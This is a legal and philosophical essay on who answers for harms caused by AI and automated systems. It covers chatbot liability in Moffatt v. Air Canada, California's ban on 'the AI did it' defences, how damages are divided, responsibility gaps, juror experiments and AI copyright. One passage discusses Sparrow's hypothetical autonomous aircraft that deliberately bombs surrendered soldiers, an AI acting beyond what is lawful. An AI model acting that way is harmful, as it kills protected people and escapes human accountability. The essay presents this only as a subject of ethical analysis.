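The majority rejected Quoine's defence and held it liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Quoine had complete technical control over the accounts, but no right to use it to reverse the trades. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such prices.

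The majority's reasoning suits deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the harder case of AI systems that can produce different outputs from the same input and that run with no human in the loop. If a language model had generated the price of ten bitcoin by itself, its programmer would have known nothing about that price. The majority's test would then tend to favour whichever company's model had made the profitable offer, and Lord Mance's question would be more useful.

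In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy required him to apply before the flight, and the airline refused to pay. As the tribunal summarised the airline's argument, Air Canada was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page, and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

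The tribunal ordered Air Canada to make up the difference in price on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. People often cite the case as showing that a chatbot's promise binds the company, but the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a better defence, although a customer could still argue that the promise was part of the contract. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

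### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has since prohibited the kind of argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which lawyers usually call AB 316 after the bill, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule has applied since 1 January 2026 and describes it as narrow.

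AB 316 does not create liability. If the cyclist's accident had happened in Sacramento, she would still have to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for her claim. The defendants could still argue

- causation, for example that she had already lost her balance on ice before she saw the robot
- foreseeability, meaning that nobody could reasonably have expected this kind of harm
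- comparative fault, such as the angle at which the maintenance firm fitted the camera
- any other affirmative defence, for instance that she sued too late.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had won with the prohibited defence, so the law was a precaution. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would read the law as excluding all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. An amendment of 2 September 2025 clarified that defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

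The prohibited defence is not always easy to distinguish from an argument about foreseeability. A manufacturer is not allowed to argue that an accident was the robot's doing because the robot chose its own route. But it might argue that the robot's software was so complex that nobody could have predicted the choice. This argument is weak for a pavement robot, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and anyone can foresee that a robot might get in a cyclist's way. It is more plausible for a general-purpose agent that harms someone by a method nobody had seen before. Even then, a developer that argues its agent was unpredictable will have to explain why it released the agent.

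The European Parliament's 2020 draft also barred operators from blaming an autonomous system. It made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, so they could not have avoided liability by showing they had been careful.

### Dividing €900,000

Suppose a court finds that the manufacturer bears 60% of the fault for the cyclist's accident, the delivery company 30% and the maintenance firm 10%. Their shares of the €900,000 are €540,000, €270,000 and €90,000. If all three can pay, she receives the full amount under any system, but if one of them is insolvent, the amount she receives depends on the system.

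Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the cyclist loses the insolvent defendant's share. Under joint and several liability, she can claim the whole €900,000 from any of the three, and the one that pays can recover contributions from the others. The last column assumes that the two solvent defendants split the insolvent one's share in proportion to their fault, as German law broadly requires.

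| Insolvent defendant | She receives, proportionate | She receives, joint | Final cost to the others, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (60%) | €360,000 | €900,000 | Delivery company €675,000; maintenance firm €225,000 |
| Delivery company (30%) | €630,000 | €900,000 | Manufacturer €771,429; maintenance firm €128,571 |
| Maintenance firm (10%) | €810,000 | €900,000 | Manufacturer €600,000; delivery company €300,000 |

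If the manufacturer is insolvent, proportionate liability costs the cyclist €540,000, although she did nothing wrong. Under joint liability, if the law redistributes the missing share among the other parties at fault, the maintenance firm pays two and a half times its own share because a company it had no control over went bankrupt. Without redistribution, the firm could lose more. If the cyclist sued only the firm, it would pay €900,000, recover €270,000 from the delivery company and lose the remaining €630,000. Supporters of joint liability reply that someone has to bear the loss, and that a party at fault should bear it before an innocent one does.

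Some legal systems combine joint and proportionate liability. In Florida liability is mostly proportionate, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*. California generally applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and proportionate liability to pain and other non-economic losses. Under California's approach, if €700,000 of the cyclist's loss were economic and the manufacturer were insolvent, she would receive €780,000, made up of the full €700,000 and 40% of the other €200,000.

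If several businesses, such as a manufacturer and an importer, are liable under the EU Directive for the same damage, they are jointly liable. A solvent manufacturer would also owe the cyclist the full amount even though the delivery company's carelessness contributed to the accident. Only her own fault, such as riding without lights, could reduce that amount.

Contracts can change who bears the final cost, but they cannot reduce the cyclist's rights under the Directive. For instance, if a small company wrote the faulty vision software, the manufacturer may have agreed in advance not to recover anything from it. The maintenance firm would also be wise to check its contracts, and it could ask the manufacturer and the delivery company for proof of insurance before it fits another camera.

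## Does responsibility require control?

The maintenance firm that fitted the camera may have to pay a bankrupt manufacturer's share of the damages, although it had no control over the manufacturer. Few people would say it also deserves the manufacturer's share of the blame. Many philosophers hold that moral responsibility requires control, and since 2004 some have argued that learning machines will therefore cause harms for which nobody is responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

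### The argument for a gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- People are responsible for a harm only if they could control and foresee it.
- Some machines do harmful things that nobody could control or foresee.
- Some harms therefore have no responsible person.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people have control over a candle because they know what it does. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from its passengers and keeps changing its own settings after delivery. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works. Matthias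 thinks society won't give up such machines, so people must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap in morality and law.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. He argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and the more the machine learns for itself, the less responsible they are for what it does, just as parents are less responsible for children who have left home. The commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical,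 because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

His argument applies only to a machine that really chooses its own targets, and he leaves open how much autonomy that takes. It does not cover the weapons of 2007, which he likened to long-range artillery. An officer who fires a shell accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place.

### Responsibility for bad luck

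The law often makes people responsible for things they could not control. The keeper of a car in Germany may have to pay for an accident that no care could have prevented, and a state is responsible for what its soldiers do even when they disobey orders. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so these rules are a problem for his argument. He could reply that the rules concern only who pays or makes amends, and that moral responsibility still requires control.

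Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, disputes even that. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous to call this bad luck and drive home. The driver owes the parents an explanation of what happened and an assurance that he took care. In Kiener's view, people are morally answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. This differs from strict liability because the driver can avoid blame and legal penalties by showing that he was careful.

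People lack full knowledge and control even when no machine is involved. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue in *Find the Gap* that if this alone removed responsibility, holding each other responsible would make no sense.

Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. It also supports a weaker kind of responsibility than Sparrow was looking for. Sparrow asked whom to put on trial for a war crime, whereas the lorry driver explains himself to the parents but has done nothing he could be tried for.

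### The choices people still make

People decide whether to build, buy and switch on a machine. Some philosophers therefore reply that a commander controls the risk of a wrongful attack even if she controls no particular attack. Sparrow's aircraft may bomb the wrong people if she sends it out, but she can prevent that by keeping it on the ground. Similarly, the manufacturer of Matthias's lift can't predict each journey but could add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

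A commander who controls a risk is responsible for taking it, but she deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable. If tests had shown that the aircraft often failed to recognise a white flag, sending it out would have been reckless. If it had made fewer mistakes than human crews in thousands of trials, she might have done nothing wrong, and the soldiers' families would have nobody to blame. The families of people who die in ordinary accidents often have nobody to blame either. But Sparrow's aircraft did something that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it, and a commander who took a reasonable risk is not guilty of that crime.

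Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no responsibility is missing in such cases. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* as follows: either some people are responsible for what the machine did, or it makes no sense to demand that anyone be responsible. This may not satisfy the families, who could complain that the army chose a method of killing for which nobody would have to answer.

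Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer in advance to take "blank check" responsibility for a robot's actions. A general asked to do this would have good reason to check the robot's test results before signing. But signing can't make a careful general guilty of murder, so the proposal is better suited to deciding who must resign than who should go to prison.

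### Many people, one crash

Several people may each be responsible for an outcome even if nobody controlled the whole course of events. Kiener gives the example of Carol, who designs a car's software to speed up when the road seems clear, and Dan, who fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for clear weather, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

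Kiener thinks both must answer for the entire crash, because responsibility does not have to be divided among the people who bear it. He therefore thinks AI leads to an abundance of responsibility. Courts do have to divide compensation, however, because the cyclist's loss is the same however many people contributed to it.

Having many responsible people can be as frustrating for a victim as having none. If twenty people contributed to an accident, each can blame the other nineteen. Kiener suggests that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer for it, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. But a victim often can't tell who contributed more without the companies' records.

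### Payment without blame

Strict liability does not fully answer Sparrow's argument, because a court can order someone to pay without finding that they deserve blame. Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes between having nobody to blame, nobody to give a public account and nobody to pay. An insurance fund can solve the last problem, but it does not provide anyone to explain to a family why someone died.

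In *War Torts* (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof distinguished payment from blame. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, but an autonomous weapon may cause a serious violation of IHL even if no one acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof proposed making states strictly liable for such violations, which she called war torts, so that victims would not need to prove that anyone had committed a crime. In a 2022 article, she extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful acts of war, whatever the weapon.

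Under the 2016 version, the families of those killed when the air-defence battery at the harbour shot down the business jet would have to show that the attack was a serious violation of IHL. The later version would require them to show only that an act of war had killed civilians. No treaty contains either rule. States sometimes pay voluntarily. After its attack on the hospital in Kunduz, for example, the United States gave families about $6,000 for each person killed.

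A rich state might treat such payments as a cost of using unreliable weapons. Crootof therefore intended war torts to supplement criminal liability, so that a commander who deliberately attacked civilians could still go to prison.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are good. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, who will both die without it. Whatever she decides, a patient she had a duty to save will die, and she may feel guilty for years. Danaher calls this a tragic choice. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this relieves the doctor of the burden only if people accept that she is no longer responsible for it.

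One objection is that a hospital that delegates the choice remains responsible for the result, just as if its managers had chosen. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when every available outcome is terrible, and that people should not have to take the blame for tragic choices. Another objection is that companies will call ordinary decisions tragic to escape responsibility for them. He acknowledges this danger and wants open discussion and confidence that the system is reliable before anyone delegates such a choice. Cigna's refusals would not count as tragic choices, because its health plans set out which treatments it had to cover. Danaher would also use social insurance funds to compensate people whom the machine unexpectedly harmed. He thinks much of the benefit comes before anything goes wrong, because nobody expects the doctor to take responsibility for the choice,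 which also makes it illegitimate to blame her afterwards.

### Responsibility without control

People who want to close a gap quickly may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist M.C. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Many accounts still focused on the operators' errors.

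The supervisor of forty delivery robots could easily become a moral crumple zone, since she has a stop button for thirty-six robots she can't see. The test driver whom Arizona prosecuted is harder to describe that way, because she could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. Mao and colleagues define a responsibility gap as a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control. That definition also fits the supervisor, although her problem is too much responsibility rather than a lack of anyone responsible.

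Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) explains how the law can encourage this mismatch. He describes "quasi-automation", in which a person only rubber-stamps a machine's decisions, for example when moderating social media posts or choosing which air passengers to search. He argues that laws tend to regulate either human decisions or automated ones. A person's signature can therefore exempt a decision from the rules on automation and make the signer appear liable, although the machine effectively decided. He proposes asking whether the person has enough time, training, information and authority. European regulators now ask similar questions under Article 22 of the GDPR, but their answers do not protect a bank clerk whose employer blames him for wrongly refusing an application.

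### How people share out blame

Experiments suggest that ordinary people blame a machine less when a human was also involved. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018 preprint; journal version 2020), participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Most cars had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. For comparison, one car had only a human driver and another had only a machine. Participants rated how much the people and machines involved were to blame for the death and how much they had caused it.

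When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed machine and human drivers about equally (50 and 53 points out of 100, not a significant difference). The results changed when the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. The table shows ratings from the second of three studies. The figures for the machine combine ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

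| Car | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human should step in | 70 | 60 |
| Human drives, machine should step in | 73 | 49 |
| Machine drives alone | Some | 76 |

The machine that drove alone received 16 more points than the one with a human beside it, although both made the same mistake. Participants did not think the machines were less competent than the humans, so perceived competence does not explain the difference. The effect disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one person or five.

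Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with the makers of cars that share control with a driver, and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. The verdict in *Benavides*, where the jury assigned the driver 67% of the responsibility, is consistent with that worry, but the participants' ratings are not percentages. The ratings in the first row add up to 130, so participants did not divide a fixed total of blame either. The humans in the first two rows were not moral crumple zones, because they could have saved the pedestrian. The passengers of the car that drove alone were closer to being moral crumple zones, since they received some blame but had no part in the driving.

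### Jurors and radiologists

A 2025 experiment asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. Some read that the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the problem or missed it too. The percentages of jurors who sided with the patient come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

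| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it; jurors knew how often its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist could have looked more closely at the scan in every version of the case. AI that missed the problem made no significant difference by itself, but jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when AI had found it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the lead researcher said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

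The jurors' reaction is reasonable if the AI's alerts are usually right, because a careful doctor would then take an alert seriously. But suppose one scan in 100 shows a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of the scans with a bleed and 10% of those without. Out of 1,000 scans, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 99, so 11 out of 12 alerts are false. A juror who hears about one correct alert can't know this unless someone explains it.

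In a newer experiment with 282 participants, the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants found that a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the alert, had failed in the duty of care. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before the alert. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) dates the study to 10 March.

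Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar order of work, in which reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's output. A hospital therefore has both a legal and a medical reason to adopt this order. But the extra reading impressed jurors even though it had not helped the patient, so a hospital could also adopt this order mainly to look careful in court.

### From experiments to verdicts

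These experiments are weak evidence of how often real patients would win, because none of the participants sat through a trial. Real jurors hear experts disagree about what a competent radiologist would have done, receive a judge's instructions on the law and then have to persuade each other. A patient must also prove that the mistake caused the injury, so a jury can find that a doctor was careless and still award nothing.

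The experiments are better evidence of what can change a juror's mind, because the researchers varied one fact at a time. The results give a radiologist's lawyer reason to present the AI's error rates, and a carmaker's lawyer reason to keep talking about the driver. These effects can also matter in cases that settle, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

In Germany and France, professional judges decide civil claims and must give written reasons. They may share other people's intuitions about alerts and drivers, but a judge who relied on a single alert without asking how often such alerts are false would give the radiologist an obvious ground of appeal.

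## The same conduct under different laws, and the case for a common definition

Suppose a trained woman sees a machine's recommendation on a screen. She has ten seconds to decide, she could refuse, and she accepts. Her legal position depends on where she works:

- She is a loan officer in Cologne. The software recommends refusing a loan that she has the power to grant.
- She is a physician at a Californian health insurer. The software recommends refusing to pay for a scan.
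- She operates an American air-defence battery. The software identifies an incoming object as a missile and recommends firing.
- She is driving her own car in Germany. The car proposes a lane change and carries it out once she confirms.
- She is an illustrator in Chicago. The software offers her a picture for a book cover.

The applicant would have repaid the loan, the patient needed the scan, and the object was an airliner. The car knocks down a motorcyclist. A rival publisher copies the picture, which is excellent.

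| Setting | Term | Test | Likely result | Who bears the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | Did a competent person with authority consider all the relevant data? | Still automated, so prohibited unless an exception applies | The bank, which risks a fine |
| Insurer | Determination of medical necessity | Did a licensed professional consider the patient's history and circumstances? | Probably an unlawful refusal | The insurer, though the patient waits for the scan |
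| Air defence | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Did the design allow for enough judgement, given the threat? | Probably satisfied | The state, if the attack broke IHL; otherwise the victims |
| Car | Driver | Was she driving, and can she show that she took care? | She was driving, and probably carelessly | Her motor insurer pays; she may be prosecuted |
| Studio | Author | Did a human determine what the picture looks like? | No copyright in the picture | The illustrator, who can't stop the copying |

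The air-defence case has a precedent. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

Some of these results would change if each person had ten minutes instead of ten seconds. The loan officer could read the file, and the refusal would then probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The physician could study the patient's history. The air-defence operator's mistake would be harder to excuse, because the law of war requires feasible precautions and many more are feasible in ten minutes. The illustrator's result would stay the same, because copyright protection in American law does not depend on time or effort.

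### Copyright, where control earns a right

Copyright gives an author exclusive rights over a work, including the right to copy and distribute it. An illustrator therefore wants to prove that she was in control, whereas a bank clerk or a driver may be held liable for having been in control.

The main American guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025). It concludes that prompts, the instructions people give to generative software, do not by themselves give a person enough control to be the author of the output, because a person can control the idea of a picture without controlling how the software expresses it.

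To illustrate this, the Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture showed the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the Office had requested. The software also added details the prompt had not specified, including the cat's breed and pose and a human hand on the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

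The illustrator could veto any picture the software produced. In Smith's terms, she checked the software, whereas copyright requires something closer to commandeering it. The Office compares repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, because each attempt gives the person another picture to accept or reject but no more control over any of them. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that someone who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery is not its author.

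Three other professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued instead that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own original conception. The Office accepts that software might one day follow instructions so closely that its own contribution becomes mechanical, so the disagreement is partly about what the software can do. The Office has said it may reach a different conclusion if the technology changes.

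If the illustrator gives the software her own drawing as well as a prompt, she already has copyright in whatever parts of it remain visible in the output. She can also protect her creative edits and her arrangement of several generated pictures.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, took a different approach in 2019, when he applied to register copyright in a picture, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author and himself as its owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because the Act measures the length of copyright by the author's life and provides for the author's widow or widower and children. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he had waived this argument before the Copyright Office, so the court did not consider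 it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026).

The courts have therefore ruled out machines as authors without deciding how much a human must contribute. According to Wolters Kluwer's scholarly commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the ruling is likely to have little practical effect because applicants can name the person who used the software as the author.

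*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in the federal court in Colorado, may show whether that works. According to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026), Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to generate a picture and then refined it in Photoshop. The Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the generated material, but he wanted to register the whole picture. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers argued that giving ideas to a machine and approving the result does not make someone an author. The case was still pending on 25 November, when Myers (2026) discussed it in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

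The Beijing Internet Court had already accepted a similar claim in *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li generated a picture of a woman, and Liu used it without permission to illustrate an article. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time*, Li had selected and ordered more than 150 prompts, set the software's parameters and adjusted both until the picture matched his conception. The court held that these choices made him the author, giving weight to how much he had chosen. The U.S. Copyright Office would instead have asked how much of the picture his choices determined.

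Chinese courts have since become stricter. In a case that the Beijing court publicised in September 2025, a content creator named Zhou claimed copyright in a picture of a cat pendant. Zhou lost because there were no records of how the picture was originally made, only an attempt to recreate it during the lawsuit (National Law Review). A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect images made only by entering prompts (Asia Business Daily, *"AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China*). China's Supreme People's Court issued general guidance on AI disputes in September 2026 but deliberately left this question open (Legal 500, *China's New AI Dispute Rules*, 2026).

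The illustrator who accepted a picture after ten seconds would therefore probably lose in Beijing too. Allen has a better claim under Chinese law, but he would have to show the court his prompts. He refused to show them to the U.S. Copyright Office, saying that this could be like explaining a magic trick.

### Why the results differ

Five causes could explain why the same conduct has such different results: the rule's purpose, who is at risk, the time available, the strength of the profession or regulator, and whether insurance is available. One way to test each cause is to compare two sets of rules that differ in that respect but are otherwise as similar as possible.

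Purpose explains well why two laws on clinicians who receive recommendations from software have different requirements. California's law on health insurers protects patients, so the clinician must actually review the case. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software determines which software the agency regulates, so the ability to review is enough. Purpose explains less of the difference between American and Chinese copyright rulings, since courts in both countries want to encourage people to create works.

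The comparison between the air-defence operator and the loan officer makes more sense if the risk of delay counts as well as the danger a mistake poses to other people. If only that danger counted, the operator would face the stricter test, because her mistake can kill everyone on an airliner. But waiting can also kill people if the object is a missile, whereas a loan applicant can usually wait another day.

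The amount of time available has a clearer effect. Air defence and financial trading differ in purpose and in what they put at risk, yet both rely on limits that people set beforehand, probably because events move too fast for case-by-case review. This doesn't excuse the bank, because the loan officer has only ten seconds as a result of her employer assigning her too many files, whereas the operator's ten seconds are set by the missile's speed. A law that treated both time limits alike would reward employers for overloading their staff.

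The effect of a profession's strength is harder to isolate. Californian law allows only licensed professionals to refuse medical care, and the state's medical association sponsored the bill. No law reserves loan refusals for licensed loan officers, who have no comparable association. But a refusal can also harm patients more than loan applicants, so legislators might have treated medicine more strictly even without lobbying.

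Insurance mainly affects whether a victim has to prove anything about control. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured car that the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A pedestrian injured by a pavement robot has to prove carelessness or a defect. Parliament could extend the insurance rule to robots, so their lack of insurance is partly a political choice. The rule was easier to adopt for cars because Britain had required drivers to have liability insurance since 1930.

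### The case for one definition

Developers and their customers often work in several fields at once. A single developer could sell the same model, with the same "accept" button, to the bank, the insurer, the army, the carmaker and the studio. Its engineers would have to work out the legal effect of clicking the button under five laws. The log of those clicks also has different uses as evidence. In Beijing, detailed records can help a creator prove authorship, while in Cologne a record of ten seconds per file is evidence against the bank.

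People also borrow terms without their original limits. The campaign group Article 36 originally demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. As Smith describes, others soon applied the phrase to weapon systems or to their "critical functions", which changes what a person has to control. A company that controls a weapon system through testing and maintenance may have no influence on a particular attack.

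Weapons negotiators are still borrowing from other areas of law. UNODA lists an event at the Geneva talks in September 2026 that compared the EU's and South Korea's AI laws to find out how "human judgment and control" could work in practice. The EU's law does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military use. Its oversight rules may still be useful to weapons negotiators, but they were not written for cases where an operator has ten seconds to stop a missile.

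Companies can also exploit the differences. An advertising agency might tell the Copyright Office that its illustrator controlled a generated picture, and then blame the software when a photographer sues the agency for copying. A common definition would prevent the agency from claiming control in one case and denying it in the other.

A person can be liable for copying without being an author, which weakens that example. Someone who photocopies a novel has no copyright in the copy but may still infringe the novelist's copyright. A court could therefore reject both of the agency's arguments without contradicting itself. The Court of Justice also closed the gap between SCHUFA and its customers by interpreting one law in light of its purpose, without a common definition of control across fields.

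### The case against it

Suppose a legislature adopted a common definition under which people control an outcome if they could have refused it. The loan officer's ten seconds would count as human control, so the bank could avoid the prohibition on automated decisions. The insurer's physician would also satisfy the law. One click would give the illustrator a copyright that lasts until 70 years after her death.

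The legislature could instead require people to determine the details of the outcome themselves. The illustrator would still have no copyright, as under current American law. But the driver would not control her car during the lane change, because the software calculated the path, and she could argue that she was not responsible for it. No operator would control an interceptor that steers itself towards its target. A treaty that required this kind of control would prohibit almost all modern air defence, including batteries that protect civilians.

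A vaguer definition would avoid these results because it wouldn't decide any cases. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines control almost exactly as the code for autonomous ships does, as purposeful action to meet an objective. The definition is useful to engineers in any industry because it covers a captain, an autopilot and a thermostat, but that breadth also means a court can't use it to decide which of them should answer for a collision.

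Smith adds that defining a term does not remove its other meanings. Whatever the new law said, drivers would still take "control" to mean holding a steering wheel, and company lawyers would still take it to mean owning enough shares.

These objections apply mainly to a definition that has to serve several legal purposes. Shared definitions already work across industries when the legal consequence is the same. The EU's product liability rules use one concept of "manufacturer's control" for robots, cars and software, because in each case the question is whether the manufacturer must pay for a defect. Article 14 of the AI Act likewise applies one duty of oversight to credit scoring and many medical devices, and providers can adapt it to the risk and context.

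### A common checklist

A less ambitious proposal is to make every law answer the same questions about control and let each field set its own thresholds. The answers for three of the examples might look like this:

| Question | Bank | Air defence | Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of what? | The refusal of a loan | The effects of an attack | The picture's visible expression |
| By whom? | A reviewer with competence and authority | Commanders and operators | The person claiming copyright |
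| When? | Before the refusal takes effect | Largely before activation | While the picture takes shape |
| With what information? | All the relevant data | The expected effects of the attack | No set requirement |
| To what legal effect? | Article 22 does not apply | The state can comply with IHL | She owns a copyright |

The last question would prevent much of the careless borrowing. A legislator who copied the bank's rule into a weapons law would have to notice that the rule releases an organisation from a prohibition, which campaigners for human control of weapons do not want. The checklist would also help the developer with five customers, which could record the same facts for each click (who clicked, what she saw and how long she had) and leave each customer to compare them with its own legal threshold.

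Some published proposals contain parts of this checklist. Smith's advice to describe a system's goals, inputs and processes covers what is controlled and by whom. Crootof and colleagues want laws to specify the role a human plays, which is close to asking about legal effect. A 2024 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes between a system and a person and the resources the transfer takes. Because it is written for every kind of organisation, it can't set details such as how many seconds a loan officer needs.

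The Chinese guidance of September 2026 is the closest any court has come to a common list. It covers civil, criminal and intellectual property cases, and National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* notes that it tells lower courts how to apply existing laws, as China has no dedicated AI law. Unless a special rule applies, a person who causes harm with AI is liable only if at fault. Hunton's *China's Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes* lists the factors that judges should consider when assessing fault:

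- the setting in which people use the system, and how autonomous it is
- how transparent the technology and information are
- the potential risks and how many people they affect
- the precautions that developers, providers and others took
- the user's ability to foresee and control the harm.

The Chinese text, in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, uses "能力" (ability or capacity) for the last factor, so a user who could have prevented the harm but never tried may be at fault.

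According to Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI*, the court also includes the user's control in a separate list of factors for deciding whether an AI product is defective. In the lane-change example, the driver's power to refuse would count towards her own fault. It might also help the manufacturer argue that the car was not unreasonably dangerous. But her control would not automatically protect the manufacturer, because the court expressly allows victims to claim against both if a defect and careless driving together caused the harm.

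The guidance doesn't weight the factors or set thresholds, so two judges could agree that a driver had ten seconds and a working override and still disagree on whether she was careless. Sector regulators could reduce that uncertainty by publishing minimum review times or requiring tests with planted errors. They would need evidence from each workplace, since ten seconds may be enough for a driver to check a mirror but not for a physician to read a patient's history.
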